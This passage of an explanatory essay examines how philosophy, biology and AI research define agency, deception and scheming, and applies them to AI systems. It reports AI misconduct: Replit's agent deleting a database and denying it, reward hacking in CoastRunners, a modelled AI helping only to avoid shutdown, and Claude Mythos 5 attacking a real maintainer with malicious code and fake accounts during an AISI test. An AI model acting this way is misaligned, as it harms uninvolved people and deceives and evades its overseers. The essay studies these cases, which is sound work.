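and if it goes left, its chance is 0.30. If someone changes *q* to 0.1, the two chances swap, and a mouse that has learned of the change will go left. It should also switch if *p* falls to 0.25, because it would then usually slide the wrong way. A rock that happens to fit a pipe blocks the water as well as any plug, but it wouldn't adapt to a wider pipe, so it isn't an agent.

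A thermostat fails too, because it wouldn't adapt if someone replaced the heater with a cooler. The thermostat together with its designers passes, because the designers would have built it differently. Similarly, Kenton and colleagues count the training process of a typical game-playing system as an agent, but not the finished system, whose policy no longer changes. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) objects that their method can find an agent in one diagram of a situation but not in another diagram of essentially the same situation. The paper replaces the yes-or-no answer with a continuous measure of how goal-directed a system is.

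In *Understanding Artificial Agency*, Leonard Dung (2025) also treats agency as a matter of degree and measures it on five scales: pursuing goals, starting activity without being prompted, affecting the world without help, planning ahead, and acting for reasons that one can reflect on. One system has more agency than another overall only if it scores at least as high on every scale and higher on at least one, so many pairs of systems can't be ranked. Dung assumes that AI agents are possible, because an account that excludes them all can't describe the differences between them. A defender of the biological view can reply that a useful definition may still be false. Dung allows that agency might need a particular material, but says research would have to show this.

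### Five cases

Suppose an AI agent has handled a firm's orders for a month. The numbers inside its model stay fixed, but it keeps notes in files and reads them before each task. The definitions give these verdicts on the agent and four other systems:

| Account | Bacterium | Company | Thermostat | Chess program | Long-running AI agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barandiaran and colleagues | Yes | Arguably | No | No | No, unless its work keeps it running |
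| Jaeger | Yes | Only through its people | No | No | No |
| Landgrebe and Smith (on intelligence) | Probably not | Only through its people | No | No | No |
| Davidson | No | Disputed | No | No | Disputed |
| Floridi and Sanders | Yes | Yes | No | Only if it learns | Yes, if the notes count as part of it |
| Kenton and colleagues | Depends on what it senses | Yes | Only with its designers | Only if it can take in new rules | Yes, if it can learn of the change |
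| Dung | Low on three scales, none on two | High on most | Very low | Has goals, may plan | Has goals, affects the world and plans; the rest is less clear |

Some of these verdicts come from the works themselves, such as Barandiaran and colleagues' verdict on the bacterium and Kenton and colleagues' verdict on the thermostat. Others apply a definition to a case its authors didn't discuss, and people could reasonably dispute them.

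A company fits a definition modelled on cells surprisingly well. It replaces its staff, pays for its premises from its earnings, and fails if it stops trading. Tomczyk, in *I Act Therefore I Live?*, argues that the self-maintenance approach, unlike the approach based on intentions, can show that groups are autonomous agents. She also notes that there is no explicit reference to being alive in the three conditions.

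Under the causal definition, the bacterium may not count as an agent by itself. If it keeps swimming only while its metabolism improves, it will change course when the sugar becomes useless to it. If it responds to the sugar molecule itself, it will keep swimming anyway, and like the thermostat it will count as an agent only together with the process that shaped it. The AI agent may fit the definition better, because it can stop using the "archive" command when someone tells it that the command now deletes files, even though its model hasn't changed.

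### What self-maintenance predicts

Ezequiel Di Paolo, who co-wrote the 2009 definition, described to Quanta Magazine how an artificial system that met it might behave. He imagined a robot that loses any skill it doesn't practise but overheats if it practises too much. Di Paolo says such a robot would care about what it did, but would care more about existing than about completing anyone's goals. It might suggest putting off a job until tomorrow, or refuse to go to Mars because of the risk.

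The essay concludes that self-preservation can't be just a step towards another goal. That may be true of *caring* about one's survival. But Russell's coffee robot disables the human's off switch because it can't fetch coffee once it is off, and it doesn't need to care about anything but the coffee. An experiment could distinguish the two kinds of system by giving each a job that it can finish only by shutting itself down permanently. A system that protects itself only for the sake of the job should shut itself down, while Di Paolo's robot should not.

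So the biological condition does predict something about behaviour, but an argument about losing control of AI doesn't need it. Jaeger infers from AI's lack of agency that an unaligned system running free is extremely unlikely, partly because algorithms rely on people to mediate their effects on the world. That premise can be tested, and it is weak for a system with access to a command line. People gave Replit's agent access to the database, but the agent issued the command that deleted it. Viruses also cast doubt on Jaeger's inference. A virus has no metabolism and relies on a cell to make its parts, so on most readings it doesn't produce itself, yet we still lose control of epidemics.

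Dung's scales are more useful here because a system that pursues goals, works without prompting, affects the world directly and plans far ahead is harder to stop than one that does none of these. A low score doesn't prove that a system is safe, since one that can only produce text might deceive people into acting for it. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist who doubts that AI has any will to survive, told Quanta Magazine that systems with access to your bank account could do catastrophic harm even if they were only playing a role.

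Machines might not always fail the biological test. Jaeger thinks that to pass it, a system would have to be able to build its own hardware, and expects any such system to come from a biology laboratory. The 2009 definition may be easier to satisfy. An AI agent could sell its services, rent its servers with the proceeds, and stop when the money runs out. Its work would pay for the computing that makes the work possible, so each process would depend on the other. The agent could adjust its prices to stay in business, as a bacterium adjusts its swimming. A critic could object that other people make the servers and that a copy of the model would survive bankruptcy, but the definition allows an agent to depend on its surroundings.

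Such an agent would have a reason to keep running apart from any customer's task. Barandiaran and Almendros suggest that language models' lack of real autonomy might be a safety feature, because a system that can create its own norms can also revolt. Anyone who agrees with them has a reason not to let an AI agent pay for its own servers.

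## Deception: definitions by intention and definitions by effect

A system that carries out only "operations" can still leave somebody with a false belief, as Replit's agent did when it denied deleting the database. James Hendler's view that such a system cannot lie rests on a definition that requires intention. Other definitions depend mainly on how a signal affects its receiver, and machines can meet some of these even if the question of whether they have minds remains unsettled.

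Lying, deceiving, misleading and being wrong are easily confused, but the sale of a used car with worn brakes illustrates the differences. A seller who knows about the brakes and tells the buyer they are new is lying, even if the buyer doesn't believe it. A second seller says truthfully that a mechanic looked at the brakes last week, but leaves out that the mechanic condemned them. If the buyer concludes that the brakes are sound, this seller has deceived without lying, which philosophers call paltering. A third seller repeats in good faith the previous owner's claim that the brakes are new. If the buyer believes it, the seller has misled the buyer, but most philosophers would not call this deception. If the buyer already knows the brakes are worn, the third seller is wrong but has misled no one.

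### The traditional definition

James Mahon's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2008) gives the traditional definition, under which a person deceives someone by intentionally causing them to have a false belief that the deceiver knows or believes to be false. Philosophers have disputed nearly every part of this definition.

The definition requires success, because nobody is deceived until they hold a false belief. Lying, on the traditional account, requires only that a speaker tell another person something the speaker believes to be false, intending that person to believe it. In Jean-Paul Sartre's story *The Wall*, a prisoner tells his guards that a comrade is hiding in the cemetery, though he thinks the man is somewhere else. The comrade turns out to be there, so the prisoner lied but did not deceive the guards about where the man was. One can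 also deceive without making a statement, as in Kant's example of someone who packs a bag as if for a holiday in order to catch a thief.

Thomas Carson also counts it as deception to maintain a false belief that someone already has. Roderick Chisholm and Thomas Feehan went further in 1977 and included making people lose a true belief or stopping them from getting one, for instance by hiding the part of a newspaper that reports an earthquake. Mahon suggests that this only keeps a person ignorant, and that being ignorant is different from being mistaken. Suppose a chatbot steers every buyer away from the subject of brakes. Some buyers will assume that the brakes are fine, and the two views disagree only about the others, who never think about the brakes.

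Mahon also considers how the belief arises. On this view, deception works through evidence that the deceiver supplies. Andrew deceives Ben if he convinces him that there are vampires in England by writing a book with a fake proof, but not if he produces the same belief by operating on Ben's brain.

The condition on what the deceiver believes matters more for machines. Carson offers a weaker version, in which the deceiver need only *not believe* that the claim is true. For example, if Michael has no idea whether a bridge is safe but convinces Gertrude that it is, and it turns out to be dangerous, he has deceived her under Carson's version. A machine with no beliefs would meet this condition automatically. If Carson's version is right, the case for excluding machines depends entirely on the word "intentionally".

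Some philosophers, including Chisholm and Feehan and later Jonathan Adler, allow that people can deceive inadvertently or by mistake. For example, Steffi tells Paul that there is a talk on "Lewis and the Christians" on Friday. She means the philosopher David Lewis, but Paul thinks she means C. S. Lewis. On this view, Steffi could have deceived Paul, while Carson and many others say that she only misled him. Both sides can agree about what Steffi said, what she meant and what Paul came to think, so their disagreement looks verbal in Chalmers's sense. Chisholm and Feehan were stricter about lying, which they thought was always a breach of faith because a liar asks for trust and betrays it.

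Definitions of lying differ on whether the liar must want to be believed. Carson imagines a student who cheated but denies it to a dean. The student knows the dean won't believe him, but the dean punishes only students who confess. Carson calls this a lie because the student guarantees the truth of something he knows to be false. Roy Sorensen defines lying more briefly as "just asserting what one does not believe". If a chatbot could assert things but believed nothing, this definition would make everything it asserted a lie, including the true statements, so Sorensen presumably wrote it for speakers who have beliefs. Hendler's definition, which requires the liar to want to be believed, is therefore one of several serious candidates, but its main rivals weren't designed with chatbots in mind either.

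### What ordinary speakers say about robots

Experiments can test whether this is simply what "lie" means in English and whether everyone knows machines have no intentions, as a defender of Hendler might claim. In *Can a Robot Lie?* (2021), the philosopher Markus Kneer had people judge cases in which a human or a robot said something misleading. Participants ascribed an intention to deceive to the robot, called its statement a lie as readily as a human's, and blamed it as much.

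Kneer's participants could call the robot a liar and still require an intention, because they were willing to say that it had one. This is a problem for anyone who thinks that the everyday word excludes machines. Perhaps the participants were speaking loosely, as people do when they attribute feelings to a printer. Their willingness to blame the robot suggests that they meant more than that, though blaming a robot in a story has no consequences for anyone.

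In a related experiment reported in 2024, Andres Rosero and colleagues had 498 people each read one of three stories, in which a robot lied about the outside world, concealed an ability, or gave the impression of an inner state it lacked. People rated the concealment as the most deceptive, and those who read that story often thought someone other than the robot was involved. So when people call a robot's behaviour deceptive, they may partly be accusing its maker or owner.

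Ordinary usage doesn't supply a theory of what intentions are, so excluding robots requires one. Usage also doesn't show that any actual robot has intentions, just as a survey of fishermen would not show that whales are fish.

### Fireflies

Biologists needed a definition of deception for animals whose intentions nobody can measure. Their favourite example involves two genera of firefly, *Photinus* and *Photuris*. *Photinus* males flash as they fly, and females of their own species flash back. *Photuris* females imitate this reply and eat the males that come to it.

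Searcy and Nowicki (2005), in *The Evolution of Animal Communication*, say that deception occurs when three things are true:

- a receiver registers a signal Y from a signaller;
- the receiver responds in a way that benefits the signaller and would be appropriate if Y meant X;
- X is not in fact the case.

In the firefly's case, Y is the answering flash and X is the presence of a female of the male's own species. For a biologist, "benefit" means leaving more of one's genes to later generations. Searcy and Nowicki are happy for others to study animal minds, but they consider mental states largely irrelevant to their question. A false alarm has the same benefits and harms whether or not the animal that gives it can form an intention.

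The benefit requirement was included to separate deception from error. A bird that mistakes a falling leaf for a hawk also gives a false alarm, but it usually gains nothing. However, if the other birds flee and leave the mistaken bird alone with the food, its error meets the definition of deception. The forum essay *Maybe Lying Can't Exist* gives a better reason for requiring a benefit. The aim is to explain communication that *systematically* moves receivers in the wrong direction. The firefly's meals explain why her species keeps flashing, whereas a lucky mistake gives no reason to expect another.

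The philosopher Brian Skyrms made the idea of misinforming a receiver exact. Artiga and Paternotte (2017), in *Deception*, set out his measure of how much information a signal *m* carries about a state of the world *q*:

I(m, q) = log₂( P(q given m) / P(q) )

The measure is zero if the signal leaves the probability of *q* unchanged, positive if the signal raises it and negative if the signal lowers it. A signal misinforms if it lowers the probability of the true state or raises the probability of a false one. Skyrms calls a misinforming signal deceptive if signals of that type also systematically benefit the sender and harm the receiver.

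Suppose that out of every 100 patches of grass, 20 hold a *Photinus* female, 5 hold a *Photuris* hunter and 75 hold neither, and that females and hunters always answer a male's flash. Before any reply, the chance that a patch holds a female is 20%. After a reply, it is 20 out of 25, or 80%. The reply multiplies the probability by four, which is 2 bits of information. If the reply came from a hunter, those 2 bits support the false conclusion that a female is there, so the flash misinforms the male.

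But the reply has also raised the probability of a hunter from 5% to 20%, which is another 2 bits, this time towards the truth. Skyrms's measure still counts the flash as misinformation, because it counts any signal that raises the probability of something false. That seems right for the firefly, but many useful signals are vague and raise the probability of several things at once. Martínez, in *Deception as cooperation*, finds a related problem, which is that theories like Skyrms's classify some perfectly cooperative signalling as deceptive.

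Artiga and Paternotte think that anyone who defines deception faces a dilemma. A definition that requires an intention excludes the firefly, which few people want to exclude, but one that doesn't has trouble separating deception from error. They reject the biologists' solution because they think deception need not benefit the deceiver or harm the victim. They also point out that some deception involves no signal in the biologists' sense, as when a fish in Lake Malawi plays dead and attacks the small scavengers that approach.

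They propose that a deceptive state has the *function* of causing misinformation. A function here is a past effect that explains why something exists, as pumping blood explains why there are hearts. The bird's alarm call exists because it warned earlier birds of hawks, so a mistaken call is an error rather than deception, even when it happens to benefit the caller. The hunter's flash is deceptive because it exists as a result of fooling earlier males. *Deception as mimicry*, a later paper, extends the account and answers objections to it.

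This carries over fairly well to trained models. If training made a model more likely to produce certain false statements *because* people believed them, the function of those statements would be to produce false beliefs, whatever the model is conscious of. If the false statements came from a gap in the training data, they would be errors. Telling these cases apart requires knowing about the training, which a user usually can't see.

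### Definitions written for AI

According to *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (Starace, Baumgaertner and Soule, 2026), a review of 18 papers on deceptive algorithms in games found that 39% gave no formal definition of deception. Starace and colleagues want laboratories to base safeguards on how much harm an algorithm could do, much as biologists do with dangerous microbes, regardless of what the researchers intend.

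In a much-cited 2024 definition, Peter Park and co-authors describe deception as "the systematic inducement of false beliefs" in the pursuit of some outcome other than the truth. The word "systematic" excludes isolated errors. The false beliefs must serve some outcome, such as winning a game or pleasing a user, but the definition doesn't require a conscious plan.

The survey *AI Deception* (Chen, Fang, Ji and colleagues, November 2025) adapts the biologists' account. A signaller sends a signal, and a receiver forms a belief from it and acts on that belief. The signal is deceptive if the action brings the signaller an actual or potential gain and is reasonable given the belief, and if the belief doesn't match the signaller's own. The survey presents this as a definition by causal effects that avoids attributing any intention to the model. But the definition still refers to the signaller's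 belief, so it needs some account of what a model believes.

The survey uses invented references to distinguish deception from hallucination. A model that makes up a citation because it lacks access to the real one has made an error, even if the citation happens to impress a user. Such falsehoods become deception when the model consistently produces them to gain trust or influence decisions. Chen and colleagues give three signs of deception that outsiders can look for: the false signal is more likely when it brings a greater benefit, it recurs in similar situations, and it changes what the receiver believes and does.

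These are good tests, but "gain" is much less clear for a model than for a firefly. It could mean the reward that adjusted the model during training, although many models receive no further reward once people are using them. It could also mean success at whatever goal the model is pursuing, or the company's revenue. If revenue counts, a chatbot whose honest errors happen to flatter customers might count as deceiving them on its owner's behalf.

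The survey also stretches "receiver" to include evaluation systems. It gives the example of a program that learned to play the boat-racing game *CoastRunners*. Instead of finishing the race, the boat circled to hit targets that earned points. Chen and colleagues describe this as a signal that influenced the reward function. But a scoring formula has no beliefs, and this one recorded exactly what the boat did. Its designers had written a bad rule, and the program exploited it. Calling that deception makes it harder to notice cases in which somebody came to believe something false.

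Christian Tarsney's definition covers only statements. A statement is deceptive about a question if it tends to move people's beliefs away from those they would hold with all the relevant information and enough time to think. Thormann gives a counterexample in *Defining Strategic AI Deception Through Generalized Propositional Attitudes*. There is no seahorse emoji, but some people on internet forums insist that there is. Suppose a model trained on their posts represents the claim as true in the same way as it represents Paris as the capital of France. When a user asks, it answers that the emoji exists and links to a forum post as its source. The answer is deceptive by Tarsney's definition, although the model has passed on what it represents as true.

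Tarsney replies, in a passage Thormann quotes, that a system that can talk its operators into connecting it to other computers is dangerous "regardless of what's going on inside its head". Thormann agrees, but thinks a narrower definition of deception would raise fewer false alarms. They may need the word for different purposes. Someone who checks a chatbot's answers before customers see them should stop the seahorse answer along with the lies, but an investigator who wants to know whether the chatbot will later mislead people about something else has good reason to distinguish the seahorse answer from the lies.

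### A game with a bluff in it

Ward, Toni and Belardinelli (2023), in *Defining Deception in Structural Causal Games*, tried to keep intention and belief in the definition while making both testable from behaviour. A structural causal game is a diagram of what affects what and who can see what, with probabilities and payoffs.

In their example, one side, which we can call the garrison, is strong with probability 0.9 and weak with probability 0.1. Only the garrison knows which it is. It either defends or retreats, and the enemy sees this and then decides whether to attack. The enemy gets 1 point for attacking a weak garrison or leaving a strong one alone, and otherwise nothing. The garrison gets 2 points if the enemy doesn't attack, plus 1 point for defending if it is strong or retreating if it is weak.

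Suppose the enemy attacks only garrisons that retreat. The garrison's points are then:

| Garrison | If it defends | If it retreats |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | 2 + 1 = 3 | 0 |
| Weak | 2 + 0 = 2 | 0 + 1 = 1 |

Both types do better by defending. The enemy can't improve on its policy either. A garrison that defends is strong nine times out of ten, so the enemy earns 0.9 points on average by leaving it alone and 0.1 by attacking. This is a Nash equilibrium, meaning neither side gains by changing its policy alone.

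Ward and colleagues say that an agent *believes* something if it acts as though it knew the thing was true and would have acted differently had it known the thing was false. The enemy never attacks, which is how it would act if it knew the garrison was strong, and it would attack if it knew the garrison was weak. So it believes that the garrison is strong, and this belief is false one time in ten.

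The test for *intention* is whether the agent would have chosen differently if the effect had already been certain. A weak garrison defends, but if the enemy were never going to attack, it would retreat and collect 3 points instead of 2. It therefore defends in order to prevent the attack.

The garrison *deceives* the enemy about its strength if it intends to bring about the enemy's decision, the enemy falsely believes that the garrison is strong, and the garrison does not believe that it is strong. A weak garrison meets all three conditions. It meets the last because the belief test requires its behaviour to depend on whether it is strong, and it would defend either way.

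The definition does not count two kinds of honest failure as deception. In the first, one submarine truthfully signals the position of a minefield to another, but noise garbles the message. The sender wanted to influence the other submarine's course, but not to give it a false belief. In the second, a tennis umpire who judges the ball correctly 99% of the time sincerely makes a wrong call. This case fails the last condition because the umpire believes the call.

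Whether the garrison counts as deceiving the enemy depends on the definition of belief. The enemy knows the odds exactly and has made a good bet and lost, so in the ordinary sense it may have no false belief. Ward and colleagues acknowledge that treating belief as all or nothing may be less precise than measuring it by degrees. More strangely, the test of the garrison's own belief can count an honest mistake as deception. Suppose the commander of a weak garrison misreads a report and sincerely thinks the garrison is strong. The commander's policy is to defend in either case, to keep the enemy away, so by the test the commander doesn't believe that the garrison is strong. Ward and colleagues also acknowledge that behaviour may not reveal what an agent believes or intends.

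The bluff also fails if fewer than half of all garrisons are strong, because the enemy then does better to attack a garrison that always defends. Similarly, animals tend to keep responding to a signal only while it is "honest on average". Searcy and Nowicki take this term from earlier biologists, and it means that receivers do better on average by heeding the signal than by ignoring it.

*A Causal Perspective on AI Deception in Games* (Ward, Toni and Belardinelli, 2022), an earlier paper, gives an account of deception that doesn't rely on belief or intention. In its example, an AI system is equally likely to be aligned with human preferences or not, and a human decides whether to shut it down after seeing whether it helps. An unaligned system loses 1 point by helping, but it gets 10 points for staying on and loses 10 if the human shuts it down. Refusing would lead to shutdown, so it helps.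 The system has an incentive to deceive because its behaviour affects the human's decision only while the human can't see whether it is aligned, and the human would decide differently after seeing this. This account also covers systems that mislead people as a side effect, which the intention test in the 2023 paper is meant to separate from desired effects. The broader account may be a more useful warning for a person deciding whether to trust the system.

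### Beliefs and desires without a mind

Thormann's definition depends on causes inside the system. It replaces beliefs and desires with more general states, called g-beliefs and g-desires. Together, these cause behaviour that tends to bring about what is g-desired if what is g-believed is true. They must also vary separately, so that a different g-belief combined with the same g-desire leads to different behaviour. Designers, training or natural selection must have given them this role.

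A thermostat qualifies because its reading and its setting can change independently and together determine whether the heating comes on. A table has no such states, and an opossum that always responds to the sight of a predator by playing dead gives no evidence of them.

Thormann says that a system *strategically deceives* someone if it meets three conditions. Its behaviour gives them a false belief or keeps them from a true one, and the system g-believes the truth. The behaviour must also come from a g-desire that they be wrong and a g-belief that it will make them so. A system that meets these conditions needs some record of what others believe, which no thermostat has. A language model might have one. Several studies have found patterns of activity inside models that track whether a statement is true, and others have found patterns that track what a character in a story believes. Thormann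 doesn't think anyone has yet established that such patterns cause a model's deceptive answers. Experiments on the causes of a model's behaviour would have to settle that.

If present models fail this definition, the evidence rules them out. Thormann argues that a system that met it would be more dangerous, because it could keep track of what its listener knows and adapt the deception to fit. A system that has only learnt a misleading reflex will use it on everybody, including people who can see through it.

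### Six cases compared

The definitions disagree most about the middle cases in the following range. A stopped clock makes someone miss a train. A *Photuris* female lures a male. A seller sincerely passes on the false claim about the brakes and profits from the sale. A poker program bets on a weak hand, and its opponent folds. A chatbot trained to increase sales tells buyers that the brakes are new, because such sentences led to sales. A human seller knowingly makes the same false claim, and the buyer believes it.

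| Definition | Stopped clock | Firefly | Honest mistake | Poker program | Sales chatbot | Human liar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional | No | No | No | Only if it has intentions | Only if it has intentions | Yes |
| Chisholm and Feehan | Yes | Only if the male has beliefs | Yes | If the opponent is fooled | Yes | Yes |
| Searcy and Nowicki | No | Yes | Yes, since it pays | If winning is a benefit | If sales benefit it | Yes |
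| Artiga and Paternotte | No | Yes | No | If training favoured bluffs for misleading | If training favoured the claim for misleading | Yes |
| Park and co-authors | No | Arguably | No | If the opponent is fooled | Yes | Only if it is systematic |
| Chen and colleagues | No | Unclear | No | Yes | Depends on what it believes | Yes |
| Ward and colleagues | No | If she would stop once males came anyway | No | Probably | If it would drop the claim once the sale was safe | Yes |
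| Thormann | No | Not if it is a fixed response | No | If it tracks the opponent's beliefs | If it tracks the buyer's beliefs | Yes |

Most of these verdicts apply a definition to a case its authors didn't discuss. Chisholm and Feehan wrote about people deceiving people, and the table extends their formula to things. The clock example shows why this extension is unsatisfactory, since a definition that requires only a false belief counts clocks as deceivers, along with the light that makes a white wall look red.

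An honest seller who says something false is the harder case for definitions by effect. Requiring that the speaker gain doesn't exclude the seller, who gains as much as a liar would. The definition must also require that the falsehood is systematic, that it exists because it misleads, or that the speaker knows it is false. Each of these conditions depends on history or inner workings, so a definition based strictly on the effect on a single listener probably can't separate deception from error.

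The poker program's opponent may not be fooled. Say there are 100 chips in the pot, the program bets another 100, and the opponent knows that one such bet in five is a bluff. Calling would win 200 chips one time in five and lose 100 the other four times, for an average loss of 40. So the opponent folds, correctly, with no false belief about how likely a bluff is. Many people would still say the program bluffed successfully, which suggests that bluffing is not quite the same as deceiving.

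The sales chatbot is a problem for definitions by intention. A buyer who is told that worn brakes are new is in the same position whether a person or a chatbot said so, and the chatbot may say so to thousands of buyers. A company that reported "no deception" because the chatbot had no intentions would be giving a misleading account of its product. Thormann's narrower term has a related gap, since a chatbot that had merely learnt to say a profitable sentence would not count as strategically deceptive. Such a chatbot would be easier to catch than a strategic one, however, because anyone could compare its claims with the cars' service records. A chatbot that made the claim only when no record was available would need a different kind of check.

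### Bullshit

A chatbot can also be described as bullshitting, which is neither lying nor making an honest mistake. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt argued that a liar has to pay attention to the truth to avoid it, while a bullshitter doesn't care whether what he says is true. In *ChatGPT Is Bullshit* (2024), Michael Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater applied this to language models, which they think produce text without regard for truth. They prefer "bullshit" to "hallucination", which suggests that a model normally perceives the world and occasionally misperceives it.

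The proposal fits many fabricated citations, and it doesn't require the model to plan to mislead anyone. It is also compatible with deception under some definitions. Michael, who vouched for the bridge with no idea whether it was safe, was bullshitting, and according to Carson he also deceived Gertrude. Chen and colleagues call it bullshit if a model's indifference to truth occasionally makes its answers more engaging, but deception if the model has learnt to gain from false beliefs in a way that persists across situations.

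"Indifference" can itself describe a state of mind. A person who is indifferent to the truth could have cared about it, whereas a stopped clock is indifferent only in the sense that the time does not affect its hands. The second sense is enough to test a chatbot. If it is indifferent to the truth about brakes, its sales talk should stay the same when the facts about the brakes change.

Suppose the chatbot can read each car's service record, and someone changes the entry for a car's brakes from "worn" to "new" and nothing else. A chatbot that praises the brakes of every car will give the same pitch as before, but one that changes the subject to the paintwork whenever the brakes are bad will start to mention them, so it would be wrong to call it "indifferent". A chatbot that gives the same pitch might still have information about which brakes are worn. One could check by asking it, when it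 isn't trying to sell a car, which cars need new brakes. A correct list would show that it could use the records, but not that they had influenced what it told buyers.

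## Scheming: what would show that a model has an aim of its own

Researchers reserve the word "scheming" for a model that covertly and strategically pursues goals its developers or users did not intend. A chatbot that hides a car's worn brakes from buyers may not qualify, since it may be doing what its owner wants. In July 2025, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, argued in *Lessons from a Chimp* that the evidence for scheming was weaker than many papers implied. They compared this research with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes.

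### From ape language to AI scheming

The chimpanzee Washoe learned 132 signs of American Sign Language, and when she first saw a swan she signed "water bird". Stories like this persuaded many people that apes could make sentences. The psychologist Herb Terrace hoped that his chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky, would eventually interpret for wild chimpanzees. But when Terrace recorded every exchange between Nim and the trainers and counted the signs, he found that the trainers had been cueing Nim without realising it. One of Nim's "sentences" was a string of 16 signs begging for an orange. The data fitted a simpler explanation, that apes sign more or less at random for things they like until somebody hands them over.

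Summerfield and colleagues find four similar faults in research on scheming. One is relying on anecdotes. In a famous example, GPT-4 posed as a blind person when it tried to hire a TaskRabbit worker to solve a puzzle that keeps bots out. People who retell the story often leave out that a researcher suggested TaskRabbit and did the browsing.

Many studies also lack a control condition that could rule out a more ordinary explanation. In one, researchers instructed a model to give wrong answers to dangerous questions, and it did. They presented this as a warning that models may hide their abilities, but a model that was only following instructions would do the same.

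Critics also complain that researchers rarely say in advance what would count as scheming. Researchers often give a model two conflicting instructions, such as to finish some maths problems no matter what and to shut itself down, and treat one response as sinister. Summerfield and colleagues imagine telling a model to recommend one dessert and then informing it that another is better. The experiment would have the same structure, but nobody would see a threat to humanity if the model wavered. This comparison is a good reason not to infer a will to survive from such results, but a shutdown command that sometimes fails is still a problem for the operator.

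Summerfield and colleagues' last complaint is about mental language. One paper showed that models can tell transcripts of tests from transcripts of ordinary conversations, and concluded that models often know when someone is testing them. Summerfield and colleagues compare this to saying that an image classifier knows whether its own computer is indoors because it can tell photographs of rooms from photographs of fields. They also hold that a deceiver must mislead somebody with false information while privately keeping an accurate picture of the truth, and that researchers who can't establish the second condition should be careful with the word "deception".

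None of this excludes machines by definition. Summerfield and colleagues say scheming is possible and the risk deserves serious study. They point out that developers often specify goals badly, that training data is full of human schemes, and that agents already set themselves intermediate goals nobody mentioned, such as downloading a software library. They ask for counts, control conditions and hypotheses that a result could refute.

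### What safety researchers replied

Safety researchers, including some who had worked on the criticised experiments, accepted much of this. They agreed that estimating how *likely* a model is to misbehave requires controls. But some experiments aim instead to find failures in a company's safety training. If the company says its model never blackmails anyone, a single case disproves the claim, even if the scenario is contrived.

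Summerfield and colleagues had answered a similar point with the example of a tennis player who calls a good serve out. They are right that one bad call doesn't tell us whether the player cheats or made a mistake. But one case is enough to disprove a claim of "never", as the safety researchers say. Counting failures also has limits when they are rare. A model that misbehaves in 1% of runs has about a 5% chance of getting through 300 runs without misbehaving.

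The researchers who replied were much less sympathetic to the criticism of mental language. Some said that removing such language would make papers harder to read and no more accurate. They also said that nobody can define strategic deception without mentioning what one party believes and what it wants another to believe. Summerfield and colleagues' own condition seems to support this, since it requires the deceiver to have an accurate picture and keep it private. However, a functional definition such as Thormann's can specify what those states do without settling whether a machine has a mind.

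### The actor and the part

Summerfield and colleagues also draw on the idea that language models play roles, which Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds described in a 2023 article in *Nature*. Different prompts can make the same model speak as a banker, a pirate or a helpful assistant, so it has no single identity. On this reading, when a model blackmails someone in an experiment, the character is scheming, not the model. Similarly, an actor who plays a gangster may break rivals' kneecaps on stage, but we can't infer from this what the actor wants or how they behave at home.

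The replies accepted the picture but drew the opposite conclusion. If a character has beliefs and desires, mental words are the right ones to describe it. People nearly always meet the default assistant, so that character's desires matter whether or not the underlying model shares them.

The comparison with an actor also assumes two things that may not hold for a model. The first is that the performer has a life off stage. Everything a model produces may belong to some role, which would leave no private conduct to compare with the performance. The second is that acts in the performance have no real effects, as when an actor fires a prop gun, but an agent with tools can change real files and write to real people.

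If a model misbehaves because it takes the situation for a story, as the role-play reading holds, then convincing evidence that the situation is real should change its behavior.

### Telling the agent that the target was real

AISI later had an incident of its own to try this on. In July 2026 it asked Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, and gave it access to the real internet. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer, who had nothing to do with the test, into accepting it. The maintainer did not accept it, and AISI found no resulting harm. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs the model went beyond the test's scope and affected real people or organisations.

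During the test, the agent called its targets "personas", so it may have taken them for characters in an exercise. In August, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026), AISI's researchers were still unsure how much it had believed this. In October they published a study in which they replayed the incident in a simulation without internet access.

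An agent on a long task periodically writes a summary of its work and continues from that summary. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) inserted as many as 16 pieces of information into the summary, suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real, unconnected person and that the internet was real, and then let the agent continue. Separately, they asked it about the maintainer and the scope of the test.

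With about four added facts about who would get hurt, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that an attack would be harmful and out of scope. But the additions did not lower the attack rate, and even with all 16, the agent continued in all 25 trials. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it continued in only three of 25.

This counts against the simplest role-play explanation, that the agent attacked because it mistook a person for a character. The replay was a simulation, and a model may suspect that, but Järviniemi and colleagues think this doesn't undermine their main findings about Mythos 5. Another role-play explanation is still possible. The agent may have been playing a determined hacker while it worked and a conscientious assistant when someone asked it a question, which would explain why its answers didn't match its actions. Järviniemi and colleagues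 suggest a similar explanation that doesn't involve role-play, that safety training may carry over better to direct questions than to long, difficult tasks. But if the agent keeps playing the hacker after 16 corrections, describing its behavior as role-play doesn't protect the maintainer.

The agent often had bad reasons for thinking the maintainer was simulated. Sometimes it argued that a proper exercise would never require an attack on a stranger, so this person couldn't be a stranger. That assumes the attack was part of the exercise, which was the point in doubt. The researchers listed 15 such invalid arguments, all of which supported carrying on. They call this "motivated reasoning" and think the likely motive was finishing the assigned task, though they admit this is hard to establish.

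Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four other incidents, in which Claude models broke into real systems after being told in the test set-up that they were in a simulation without internet access. A configuration error had made this false. Those models had a much better excuse for treating the systems as unreal.

Whether Mythos 5 was scheming depends on the goal in question. AISI wanted it to retrieve the data, but nobody wanted it to manipulate a stranger along the way. Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) quotes Anthropic calling the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". A model can fit that description without having an aim of its own. For the fake accounts, the description also fits Summerfield and colleagues' condition fairly well, because an agent that has just created several accounts has accurate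 information about who is behind them.

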